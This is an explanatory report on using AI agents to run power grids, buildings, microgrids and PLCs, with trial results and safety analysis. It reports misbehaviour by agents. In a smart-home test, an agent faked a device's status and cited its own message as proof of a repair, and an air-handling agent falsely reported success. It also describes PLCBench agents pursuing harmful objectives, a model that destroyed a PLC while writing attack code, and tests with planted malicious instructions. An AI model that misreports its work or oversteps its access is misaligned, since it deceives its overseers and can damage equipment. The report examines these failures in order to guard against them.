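The official *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traces the start of the blackout to northern Ohio. The alarm software of FirstEnergy, the local utility, stopped working shortly after 2 p.m., and its operators did not notice. From about 3 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the utility had let grow too tall. Relays correctly disconnected the lines, and the power moved to others. Just before 4:06 p.m., a relay disconnected a fourth major line, although it had no short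 circuit. The line's current was so high and its voltage so low that the overload matched the relay's settings for a distant fault. Over the next seven minutes, lines and generators tripped across the region.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) reports that investigators mainly blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, the part of an alternating current that affects voltage without delivering energy. Operators had about an hour between the first tree contact and the cascade, and might have prevented it by disconnecting enough customers around Cleveland and Akron.

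An agent could plausibly have helped during that hour, for example by noting that lines had tripped but no new alarms had appeared. It would have needed data from outside the failed alarm system, but it would not have needed authority to do more than advise. A simple timer that reported when the alarm software stopped updating would have caught the same fault. Once the cascade began, nobody could have reviewed an agent's proposals fast enough.

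### The Iberian blackout of 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 left even less time. A panel of 49 experts investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe in Europe in over 20 years and the first in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Under the rules at the time, many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they produced, so when they cut their output, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which draws on the panel's report, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW starting at 12:32 p.m., and voltages began to climb.

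At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) records the loss of another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and tripped more plants. By 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the Granada trip, Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid.

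Load shedding worked as designed but could not help, because it was meant to correct low frequency. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, notes that shedding load even raised the voltage further. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronized with the rest of the continent either.

Some plants' protection systems were badly set. Power Magazine reports that certain plants disconnected at voltages below the prescribed limits, and that others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a voltage spike pass. Shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

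The panel recommended more conventional automation: automatic switching for the reactors, generators that respond directly to voltage, and better checks on protection settings. All of these are fixed responses to a measured quantity. An agent might still have been useful months earlier, for instance in comparing thousands of protection settings with the rules.

The Iberian case also shows how ordinary setpoint changes can contribute to a blackout. ENTSO-E found that rapid changes in the output targets of these plants changed the voltage about as abruptly as switching equipment on or off sometimes does. Each target could be within its plant's permitted range, so if many agents responded to the same price by cutting output at once, range checks at each plant would pass every command.

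Automatic protection can also fail to do its intended job. In July 2025, a broken wire in the Czech Republic started a series of outages that cut one area off from the rest of the grid. Load shedding activated there, but generation fell so far short of demand that the area collapsed immediately, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

### Whether an agent is just more automation

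Supporters of agents can reasonably argue from this history that an agent is one more controller, and that the owner should judge it by its error rate like any other. Automatic controls already disconnect whole districts without human approval, and they have made some blackouts worse. Human operators, who are the real alternative to agents for slow decisions, missed an hour of warning in 2003.

NERC requires the owner of a remedial action scheme to list the conditions that trigger it and the actions it takes. A general agent is hard to describe this way, because the conditions would include every combination of readings, alarm messages and maintenance notes it might read, and the actions would include every sequence of commands its tools allow. Even an agent limited to ten setpoints, with five permitted values for each, can choose among almost ten million combinations, before counting the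 order and timing of its changes.

A governor can hold a valve in countless positions, so an agent's large number of possible actions is not a decisive objection. But a few settings determine every position the governor chooses, while a language model may respond very differently to two almost identical readings. Engineers can run an agent through a thousand simulated faults to estimate how often it fails on similar cases, but they cannot predict its response to an untested case from its settings, as they can for a relay.

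Economic dispatch is the best precedent for an agent. Like an agent, it chooses among more combinations than anyone could test, yet operators rely on it every five minutes because separate software can check whether each solution meets demand and keeps every modelled line within its limit. If no new solution arrives, generators can keep their last targets while governors and automatic generation control correct the imbalance for a time. Operators could trust an agent for similar reasons if it proposed slow changes from a fixed list and each change was checked independently. The check would have to cover the whole network as well as the individual plant.

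The precedent does not extend to relays, load shedding or remedial action schemes. These have to work when other controls have failed, often with no time to check and correct a model's answer. An agent could help engineers study these systems' settings, but replacing their fixed logic with a language model would remove the predictability that makes them useful.

NERC also requires a new review when an owner changes the conditions a remedial action scheme monitors, the actions it can take, or its logic, unless the logic change only corrects an existing error. A new model version, a rewritten prompt or an added tool would therefore each require another review. Coordinators have up to four months to complete one. If reviews took that long, an agent whose vendor updated the model every month would never run an approved version.

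## Trials of AI agents in power grid operation

How much a trial shows about live operation depends on the agent's access to the real grid. In a simulation, the agent acts on a model of a grid, so its mistakes harm nobody. In shadow use, it reads data from the real grid, and engineers record the actions it would have taken without carrying them out. An advisory agent recommends actions to operators, who can ignore them. The agent's commands reach switches and generators only in live control, with or without a person approving each one. Researchers have worked mostly in simulation, and grid operators have mostly tried agents that advise staff or help with studies and paperwork.

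### Contests in running a simulated grid

Before language models could use tools, researchers tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The French transmission operator RTE began a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, held every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). Contestants wrote agents that had to keep a simulated grid supplying all its customers.

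The main danger in the contests was a cascade of overloaded lines, as in the 2003 blackout. Changing the generators' output relieves an overloaded line but costs money. It is cheaper to change the grid's topology, or how its parts connect. At a substation with two busbars (the conductors that equipment attaches to), operators can move some lines from one busbar to the other. The substation then behaves like two separate ones, and power takes different routes.

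Power grid operation is difficult for AI agents because there are so many possible actions. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers. Each of these seven connections can be attached to either of two busbars, which allows 2⁷ = 128 arrangements. Swapping the busbars makes no electrical difference, which halves the number, and further exclusions leave 55 possible actions. A large substation can have more than 65,000 possible actions.

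*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest. Each agent had to run the grid through 24 separate weeks in five-minute steps, choosing from more than 70,000 switching actions and a range of generator adjustments. The robustness track included a simulated opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, while the adaptability track varied the share of renewable energy. An agent scored 0 for a week if it did no better than doing nothing, 80 if it kept the grid running to the end, and up to 100 if it also cut costs.

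A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with average scores of 59 and 51. The team cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network to rank them. The agent simulated the highest-ranked actions and chose the one with the best result. Every top-ten entry on both tracks simulated actions before taking them. The teams also added fixed rules, such as doing nothing unless a line was close to its limit.

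Simulation accounted for much of the success. The runner-up on the adaptability track used no machine learning. It tried actions from a fixed list of 200 in the simulator and scored 49, two points behind Baidu. Learning helped more against the opponent, where a similar program scored 41 and Baidu scored 59. A buyer considering any newer agent can ask how well a plain program would do with the same simulator and list of actions.

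Even the best agents left nine of the 24 weeks on the robustness track unfinished, almost all of them in winter, when demand was high. On the adaptability track they left seven unfinished, all with a large share of renewables. Some of those weeks may have been impossible to finish, but nobody can be sure, because there are too many possible actions to find the best response. Marot and colleagues expected the technology to lead to assistants for operators rather than to a fully autonomous system.

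RL2Grid turned the contest software into a standard benchmark. Marchesini and colleagues developed it with RTE, the British operator National Grid ESO and the German operator 50Hertz. It has 39 tasks on simulated grids of 14 to 118 substations, and each task covers a month of operation. The researchers greatly improved every learning algorithm they tested by adding two simple rules based on human operators' habits: reconnecting lines when possible and leaving the grid alone when nothing is wrong. They also say simulators must become more realistic before anyone can develop such agents for real use.

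### GridDebugAgent and its repair loop

Language models need no training on a particular grid and can take requests in ordinary language, but they are poor at calculating power flows. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, asked several models to calculate the flows in standard test networks, which are described by their number of buses (the points where lines, generators and customers meet). Without a solver, software that calculates flows and voltages from the laws of physics, GPT-5.5 misjudged the power on each line by an average of 3 MW in a 14-bus network and 99 MW in a 118-bus one. With a solver, the error was a few thousandths of a megawatt.

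Rojas and colleagues' GridDebugAgent therefore leaves all calculation to a solver. The agent receives a simulated grid with a fault and works in a loop:

1. Fixed rules diagnose the type of failure, and the language model asks for any further data it needs.
2. The model chooses a repair, such as adjusting a generator, switching a line or disconnecting some customers, and software applies it to the simulated grid.
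3. The solver calculates the new flows and voltages.
4. Software checks them for violations, meaning overloaded lines or voltages more than 5% from normal. If any remain, the model uses the results to choose another repair.

The loop ends when the grid has no violations or after 50 rounds. In one example, the loss of a line left two buses with voltages 7% and 9% above normal. The agent lowered the voltage setpoints of two generators, ran the solver again and found no violations.

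The researchers compared the agent with the same model making a single attempt, using 13 scenarios on each of three networks. The scenarios included line outages, faulty equipment and cases in which the solver at first found no solution.

| Network | Repaired in a single attempt | Repaired by GridDebugAgent | Violations at the start | After a single attempt | After GridDebugAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
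| 14-bus | 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 | 48 | 36 | 8 |
| 30-bus | 3 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 128 | 122 | 67 |
| 57-bus | 0 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 321 | 317 | 162 |
| Total | 3 of 39 | 17 of 39 | 497 | 475 | 237 |

A scenario counted as repaired only if the solver found no violations afterwards. The agent therefore could not raise its score by wrongly reporting success, as agents did in Joo and Kim's air-handling plant.

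The comparison does not show how much the loop itself contributed, because the single-attempt model also had no solver, simulation or memory. It could propose only one action, so it could not have made both setpoint changes in the example above, however accurately it diagnosed the fault. A fairer test would give both versions the same tools and vary only the number of rounds.

The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model might well repair more than 17 scenarios, but it would still have to handle larger networks. The agent averaged 13 tool calls on the smallest network and 42.5 on the largest, and some runs reached the limit before the repair was complete.

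Rojas and colleagues compared an agent that schedules electric-car charging with a conventional optimiser, which searches for the best settings mathematically, but they did not make this comparison for GridDebugAgent. The charging agent called an optimiser and produced exactly the same schedules as the optimiser alone, but took about 30 seconds instead of less than one. The language model added the ability to accept a request in plain English and explain the answer, which may be worth the extra time to a planner.

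### Three other language-model systems

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber et al., 2025) divides a similar loop among several language-model agents. One plans a set of actions, another applies them to a copy of the simulated grid, and a third checks the result. If the plan has not helped, the software restores the copy and the planner tries again. Four of the six models tested solved every scenario, on networks of up to 69 buses with as many as 29 violations at once. The two smallest models solved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took under 6 seconds on average, while the larger ones took more than 16.

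These success rates look far better than GridDebugAgent's, but the tasks and permitted actions differed. Grid-Agent could place new batteries wherever they would help, and most models did so often. A control room cannot install a battery during an emergency, so some of the solutions are closer to planning advice than to operating commands. Zhang and colleagues present the system as an exploration and leave the comparison with conventional optimisers to future work.

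GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, only analyses grids. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) connected language models to a solver that finds the cheapest safe output for each generator and to a tool that simulates the loss of each line in turn. All six models tested obtained a solution for a 118-bus network. When asked for the five most critical lines, five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini had the same tools but listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165%, so a reliable solver did not guarantee consistent answers.

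One of GridMind's worked examples also shows why an owner should check a solution even when the solver reports success. The solver reported success on the 118-bus network, and an automatic quality check gave the solution 7.2 out of 10. Yet the reported generation was 374 MW below the reported demand, which is physically impossible without imports or disconnected customers. The agent pointed out the mismatch and suggested that the totals came from inconsistent data, but a person still had to find out whether that was true.

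Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, concentrated on restricting the model. Their control-room assistant works on a simulation of the Greek transmission network with 35 buses, supplied with historical measurements. Ordinary software outside the model enforces four rules:

- The model can use only the tools on an approved list.
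- It can take only a limited number of steps per request.
- Any action that changes the system or sends a notification needs an operator's approval.
- Every number the operator sees comes from the calculation software or the database, never from the model's own text.

The rules held in all 1,416 runs with four different models, including those where the researchers planted malicious instructions. Checking took 12 to 16 milliseconds, while a whole request took about two seconds. When the researchers removed the software layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have needed approval. This was almost inevitable, because nothing was left to stop the actions and ask for approval. A more informative result is that only 39% of the answers produced without the layer had numbers that the data supported.

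Even with these rules, the assistant chose the wrong tool or inputs in 11 of 310 runs of the main test. In one case, it retrieved a solar forecast when the request was for wind, so the number was real and correctly labelled but not the one requested. In three of 60 approval tasks, the model proposed an action on one line although the request named two. A script approved the proposals in place of an operator, so the test does not show whether a person would have noticed the error. Mylonas and colleagues plan to study that with operators in a simulated control room.

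### What grid operators have tried

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In October 2026, its chief strategy officer ruled out handing the grid over to AI in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026). PJM already uses HyperQ, a tool it developed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from power plants that want to connect. The tool checks, for instance, whether developers have proved that they control the site. This work gives it no authority over the grid. Khan lists outage planning, forecasting and operator training among possible further uses.

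The California Independent System Operator, which manages the grid for about 80% of the state, has tried agents closer to the control room in an outage management pilot with the software company OATI. Outage management involves deciding when equipment can safely be out of service. OATI says the system analyses data and operating procedures to streamline this work. According to Latitude Media, operators were testing four agents one at a time in July 2025 and hoped to have the pilot integrated by December. The published plans describe help with procedures and do not mention permission to switch equipment.

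RTE is now connecting language models to its engineers' simulation software. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes a study plan, a person approves it, and the agent runs the simulations. In early tests on models of RTE's full-size grids, the agent loaded the network, simulated equipment failures and retrieved the results. RTE has not yet published success rates. The agent can change the simulated network but not the real one. Picault and Goubet want experts to validate critical actions.

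Research organisations are building advisory tools for grid control rooms. The EPRI (2026) webinar series for grid operators includes aLLarMa, a language-model application that helps operators interpret alarms. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) is developing an assistant called eGridGPT to sort through 1,000 alarms an hour and automate outage studies (NLR, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). *Grid-Orch* (Liu, Dong and Lian, 2026) presents an agent, built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that simulates local distribution networks. The agent can run entirely on a utility's own computers, which matters where security rules restrict cloud connections.

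None of these projects documents an agent with live authority to switch lines or dispatch generators. That does not rule out live use at any operator, including ERCOT in Texas and TenneT in the Netherlands, because a utility can test an agent without announcing it. But a supplier who claims that language models already routinely control live power grids should be able to name the grid, the commands the agent may issue and how long it has been in use.

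### What the tests leave out

The test networks are small. Zhang and colleagues note that transmission networks can have thousands of buses, while GridDebugAgent's repair rate fell from 62% at 14 buses to 23% at 57. A larger grid has more possible actions and produces more data than a language model can read at once. Picault and Goubet's software therefore filters the simulation results before the agent receives them. This creates a safety concern because the agent cannot respond to a problem that the filter has removed.

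The standard networks are also public, so models have probably seen them in training. Rojas and colleagues therefore randomized the loads and generator settings in their power-flow test. A grid owner can avoid the problem by testing on a private model of the actual grid.

Most simulations supply perfect data. Agents in the 2020 contest could see the complete state of the grid at every step, and the simulator they used to test actions ran on the same model that determined the actions' real effects. In a control room, a sensor can fail or a breaker can be open when the screen shows it closed. The solver then calculates flows from the wrong grid state and may show a switching action as safe when it would overload a line. Mylonas and colleagues included missing and corrupted data, and their assistant handled 94% of the missing-data runs correctly. In most of those tasks, the correct response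 was to warn that the data was incomplete, which is easier than choosing a safe action with incomplete data.

The faults are also of a kind that the solver can handle. A power-flow calculation gives the steady state that a grid would settle into after a change, but leaves out the seconds in between, when voltages swing and relays may trip. Much of the Iberian collapse happened during such a transition. A repair that ends in a safe steady state could still cause a trip before the grid reaches it, and a check based only on power flow would miss this. Rojas and colleagues list real-time control and the coordination of protective devices among the problems they have not addressed.

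Tests that begin with a fault also reveal little about how an agent behaves when the grid is running normally. Only three of GridDebugAgent's 39 scenarios used an unmodified network. A live agent that reviewed the grid every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions a year, most of them when nothing was wrong. If it took a harmful action once in 10,000 decisions, it would take about ten a year. Even needless switching can wear out equipment, and Marchesini and colleagues note that experts disagree about how much switching equipment can withstand.

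Testing alone would take a long time to rule out rare errors. Mylonas and colleagues calculate that 1,416 runs without a violation are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 0.21%. At one decision every five minutes, that would mean up to about four violations a week. Ordinary software that engineers can inspect enforces their rules, which is a better reason to trust the rules than the test results.

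None of the papers on GridDebugAgent, Grid-Agent, GridMind and the Greek assistant reports a shadow trial, which would fill some of these gaps. In such a trial, the agent would receive the control room's own data, faults included, through both winter and summer peaks. Engineers could compare its proposals with the decisions of the operators and of a conventional optimiser, and count how often it proposed acting when it should have waited. They would still need simulation to estimate how the grid would have responded to the agent's proposals, because only the operators' decisions would be carried out.

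## Tests of agents on buildings, microgrids and process equipment

Researchers have gone further in testing agents on buildings and laboratory equipment than on power grids, and in a few experiments a model's output has changed the settings of real machinery. A bad temperature setting usually only makes an office uncomfortable for an hour or two, so owners are more willing to allow a test. Rooms also warm and cool slowly, which gives a language model time to answer.

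### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known AI controller for cooling used neural networks trained on a data centre's sensor records, not a language model. In 2016, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind reported that it had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. At first, the system only made recommendations to operators, but in 2018 Google announced that it had let the system control cooling directly. Every five minutes, the networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the system picked the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the settings again before applying them, and operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

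Savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the networks learned from more data. Google measured them against the same plants' earlier performance, so the figures don't show how much carefully retuning the old controls would have saved. In 2022, DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane reported savings of 9% and 13% over the existing controls at two other sites.

Google's neural networks had to learn from a plant's own records and could control only that plant's cooling. A language model can start work in an unfamiliar building from a written description, which would save much of the effort of training a network for each plant if the results were as good.

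### A language model in a Yokohama office

*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 during one winter in a working office in Yokohama, Japan. The office had seven heating and cooling units and about 19 people on an average day. Every two hours, the model received temperatures, weather data, estimated power use and the workers' ratings of their comfort. It chose a temperature for each unit or switched it off. The prompt limited temperatures to a range such as 18 to 26 °C, and people checked the settings, so the model had supervised authority.

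The office used 47.9% less electricity under GPT-4 than with the units' normal settings, and the workers' discomfort score fell by 26.4%. A second version of the system also gave GPT-4 descriptions of an overhead map showing where people were. It saved less electricity (35.0%) and improved comfort by about the same amount. The trials of both versions and the normal settings covered at most 30 weekdays in total. The savings remained statistically significant after Sawada and colleagues adjusted for outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

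The normal settings were easy to beat, however, because they held every unit at 23 °C all day. On one day, GPT-4 set an area to 20 °C and switched its unit off once the people there reported they were comfortable. A programmable thermostat could have made similar changes. Sawada and colleagues also cite an earlier trial of model predictive control, a conventional method that forecasts how a building will respond and searches for the best settings. In that trial, the method cut heating and cooling energy by 40% in a real office over two months. The two buildings are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests conventional methods can achieve savings of this size too.

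GPT-4 also made mistakes that a thermostat would not. In a preliminary test with a target of 22 °C, it assigned more cooling to a room at 19 °C than to one at 23 °C, and only about 30% of its answers put the rooms in a consistent order. For the office trial, the researchers asked the model for each decision ten times and used the most common answer. Without the map, the model could still switch off a unit while people were sitting nearby, because it did not account for anyone who had not sent a rating.

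### Simulated offices and the choice of rival

Few other language models have controlled the heating or cooling of real buildings. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026 and found no sustained use in routine operation. Of the 15 papers on control, 12 relied entirely on simulation, and two of the other three described the Yokohama trial. Joo and Kim's air-handling plant is another live case.

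In one of the simulated studies, a language model controlled a hospital's chillers and used 1.9% less energy than a policy written by experts, which is a strong baseline. Neubauer and colleagues point out that the work was presented as a field study, although the controller ran on a simulation calibrated to the plant. Because savings depend on the baseline, a controller that saves 1.9% compared with an expert policy could be as good as one that saves 47.9% compared with a fixed thermostat.

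*ThermoLLM* (Bhatt, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model against several other controllers in a simulated five-zone office. Every 15 minutes, the model set a heating and a cooling temperature for each zone. Its prompt included a description of how the zones and equipment were connected and a record of the previous ten steps. The other controllers were fixed seasonal rules, a predictive controller that had learned a model of the building, a reinforcement-learning controller, and DARLIN, an earlier language-model controller that consults research papers. Each ran for a week in January and a week in June in three climates.

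The table shows how often the conditions in occupied zones fell outside the comfort range, as a percentage of the readings.

| Case | Fixed rules | Predictive controller | Reinforcement learning | DARLIN | ThermoLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January | 62.0 | 20.0 | 31.4 | 12.9 | 5.4 |
| New York, January | 56.7 | 22.6 | 32.1 | 14.0 | 5.9 |
| Arizona, January | 21.5 | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
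| Chicago, June | 18.2 | 32.9 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| New York, June | 19.8 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| Arizona, June | 8.0 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 | 9.7 |

ThermoLLM came first in all six cases in a ranking that weighted comfort and energy use equally. The fixed rules kept people slightly more comfortable in every June case but used more energy. In January, the rules used the most energy of any controller and provided the least comfort.

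That January result is due more to the rules than to the language model. In Chicago, the average comfort score under the rules was −0.48, and anything below −0.5 counted as too cold, so a slightly warmer setting would have removed many of the violations. The predictive controller may also have been at a disadvantage, because its designers had judged it against a wider comfort range. Neither controller is a good substitute for one that an engineer has tuned to the building and the test.

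Bhatt and colleagues also repeated the Arizona June week five times. ThermoLLM used 305 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 kWh. DARLIN used the same language model with the same settings, but its standard deviation was 36 kWh. DARLIN used the model to summarise research papers before each decision, and differences between these summaries affected its control settings. An owner therefore has to test the repeatability of the whole agent, because testing the language model alone would have missed this difference.

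In ThermoLLM, software checked every proposed setting and fell back on fixed rules if one was invalid. The fallback was used in 0.07% of steps, about once every two weeks. The check did not cover comfort.

The language model's fees came to $13.25 for each simulated week. At an illustrative electricity price of 15 cents per kWh, ThermoLLM would have to save 88 kWh a week to cover them, in an office that used only 305 kWh in the Arizona test. The fees would be easier to recover in a large building, which has more energy to save, or with a cheaper model.

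### Running a home on a car battery

A microgrid is a small power network, such as one serving a hospital or a military base, that can run on its own generators and batteries when the main grid fails. Its controller controls how much power each source supplies and which equipment is disconnected when power runs short. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) studied this problem in a single simulated house that drew on an electric car's battery during a power cut.

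The agents could change the car's charging rate, switch appliances on and off, and adjust settings such as the heating. Depending on the case, they had four hours' warning of the power cut, one hour's warning or none. During the cut, they had to supply critical equipment, such as a breathing machine, and keep at least 30% of the car's charge in case the family had to leave. Afterwards, they had to return every device to its earlier state. Nine models each ran 15 variations of the three cases with two prompts, for 810 runs in total.

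A program produced the second prompt by rewriting the first to improve the results. The table gives the average results for five of the models, first with the original prompt and then with the rewritten one.

| Model | Critical demand met | Battery left | Faults fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 84%, 62% | 20%, 28% | 94%, 94% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93%, 77% | 15%, 20% | 96%, 94% |
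| GPT-5 mini | 96%, 85% | 16%, 20% | 81%, 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95%, 87% | 7%, 15% | 56%, 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92%, 94% | 7%, 7% | 37%, 4% |

With the rewritten prompt, six of the nine models kept more charge in the battery but supplied less of the critical demand. The family should decide whether that is an improvement, since it depends on how likely they are to need the car. An owner who lets software tune an agent's prompt could change such a priority without noticing.

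Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez did not include a conventional controller, so these results are hard to judge. With an hour's warning or less, no model reached an average final battery charge of 30%, but the target may have been impossible in many of those runs. The preparation stage is easier to judge. With four hours' warning, the best agents added about 41 percentage points of charge, roughly what the charger could deliver at its maximum rate. A fixed rule that set the charger to maximum after any warning would have done as well. With the original prompt, six of the nine models added only about 20 points, close to what the charger added by default.

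Some of the failures would be serious in a larger system. One agent switched off a fridge marked as critical. Another was supposed to restore a smart plug that had not reconnected after the power cut. It published a message that the plug was online, then used its own message as proof that the repair had worked. Any other automation relying on the plug's status would have received the same false information. An agent therefore must not be able to write to the data that people or software use to check its work.

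Conventional controllers set a high standard for battery dispatch. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) tested a simple predictive controller that planned from the previous day's data and achieved 99.2% of the result of the benchmark, a mathematical optimiser. A language model could improve very little on that, although it might help by using information that the optimiser's equations omit, such as a maintenance crew's written notes.

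Tests designed for language models can also tolerate more mistakes than real equipment does. In *OdysseyArena* (2026), a model chooses the daily output of thermal, wind and solar plants and a battery over 120 turns. The simulated grid collapses only after the model breaks the demand or budget limit three times in a row. A real microgrid cut off from the main grid must match supply and demand second by second.

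### Two laboratory heaters

Vyas and Mercangöz's experiment with laboratory heaters, which also tested response times, allows a direct comparison between a language model and a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the most common type in industry. A PID controller sets its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. A fan blew constantly on one of two small heaters, and the controller had to keep their average temperature at a setpoint. The language model could set each heater's power between 0 and 0.3 watts.

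GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the PID controller, although Vyas and Mercangöz describe their performance as similar. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was 1.03 degrees, 35% larger than the PID controller's 0.76. In simulation, where both faced the same conditions, GPT-3.5's error was 2.9 times the PID controller's. GPT-4o, a more capable model, had a larger error still, and two small Llama models did worst.

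On the real heaters, a checking step sent back 39 proposals that would not have brought the temperature closer to the setpoint and 20 with a power outside the permitted range. The models often got the physics wrong, for example by ignoring heat lost to the room. In one case, a model's temperature prediction was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, when the true temperature had risen by only about half a degree.

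These models are old, and those of late 2026 would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even so, a language model that merely matched a PID controller at controlling a single temperature would be no reason to replace it, since the PID controller works in milliseconds at almost no cost. A language model is more likely to be useful when something breaks and the usual control no longer works.

The same paper therefore includes a planning test. The researchers generated 180 random maps of operating states, and each model had to find a permitted route from a fault to normal operation. With up to five corrections, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini succeeded every time, while a small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest maps. This test didn't compare the models with a conventional method either, though an ordinary search algorithm would find the shortest route on every map. In a real plant, drawing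 up the map is harder than finding a route, because engineers rarely know every fault in advance. The researchers' later experiment, OperAItor, used faults in a simulated chemical plant instead of abstract maps.

### What attack studies show about real controllers

In all the experiments above, the researchers told the model what it could control. PLCBench, published in August 2026, tested agents without that information. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes, such as a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. They gave each agent a harmful objective and a description of the process, but did not tell it which of the controller's values mattered. An agent succeeded only if it kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, according to a separate record of the process.

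Five models made 240 attempts, of which 75 (31.3%) succeeded. With no agent connected, the processes ran for a full hour without entering a harmful state, so the agents' actions were responsible for the harmful states. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, but it succeeded in all three attempts with only nine of them. The result of a single trial therefore does not reliably predict what an agent will do next time.

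An agent's lack of information about a plant therefore gives the owner little protection. An agent meant only to read data may be able to work out how to change the process if it can reach a PLC over the network. The owner has to limit access through the network and the agent's tools, because those limits don't depend on how much information the agent has. The experiment does not measure how often agents cause harm by accident, because every agent in it was trying to cause harm.

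In the 62 attempts where the agent changed a relevant value without holding the harmful state, some agents never moved the process far enough. Others briefly reached a dangerous condition before the control program or its protective functions pushed the process back. The task with four linked tanks was especially difficult because changing the level in one tank affected the others. Of the 33 attempts that changed a relevant value in that task, 11 succeeded.

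When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents better feedback by letting them see more of the process, the success rate among attempts that had changed a relevant value rose from 44% to 64%. Restricting what an agent can see may therefore make an attack harder, but it also makes it harder for the agent to notice its own mistakes.

Unlike the simulated processes, real equipment cannot always be reset after an attempt. Jones's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with extensive help from a human expert, to develop attack software for a PLC. One program that the model generated and tested wrote to part of the controller's permanent memory, and the device never worked again.

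The researchers had asked for attack software, so the failure is weak evidence of how often routine control would destroy a PLC. But they had not asked the model to disable the device, and it did so while trying to carry out their instructions. Forescout considers an authorised agent that takes the wrong action a more immediate risk than one that decides on its own to attack. A saved copy of the control program would not have helped, because the PLC could no longer run it. An owner who lets an agent make changes at this level needs a spare controller and a way to keep the process safe while someone installs it.

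## Agents that read and write control logic

An agent that changes a setpoint works within a program that engineers have already tested. An agent can also write the control logic, the program that turns sensor readings into commands to equipment. It can do this on an engineer's computer, and the plant keeps running the old program until somebody loads the new one into the controller. An owner can therefore use an agent for programming without giving it write access to the controller, as long as a person controls the loading.

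### From a written request to a running program

Engineers write PLC programs in the five languages of an international standard, IEC 61131-3. Most research on language models uses Structured Text, which Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM4PLC*, describe as the only one that resembles conventional programming. A complete process has seven steps:

1. Specification: an engineer describes what the equipment must do and names the sensors and outputs.
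2. Draft: the model writes the program, ideally after reading the plant's existing project so that it uses the right names.
3. Compilation: a compiler translates the program into a form the controller can run. If it reports errors, such as an undeclared variable, the model corrects them.
4. Simulation: software runs the program one scan (one pass of the PLC's cycle) at a time and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A fuller simulation also models the equipment.
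5. Formal check: a model checker searches every state that a mathematical model of the program can reach for one that breaks a stated property. If no such state exists, the property is proved for that model.
6. Human review: an engineer reads the program and the results and decides whether to use it.
7. Download: engineering software copies the program into the controller.

An agent usually goes through steps 2 to 5 several times, and each correction can break something that worked before. In *SemaPLC*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that discards all earlier check results whenever the agent edits the program. The system also compares the agent's reports of success with a log of the checks that ran. Without such rules, an agent could edit a program after it had passed every test and deliver the new version untested.

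### A pump that runs dry after a power cut

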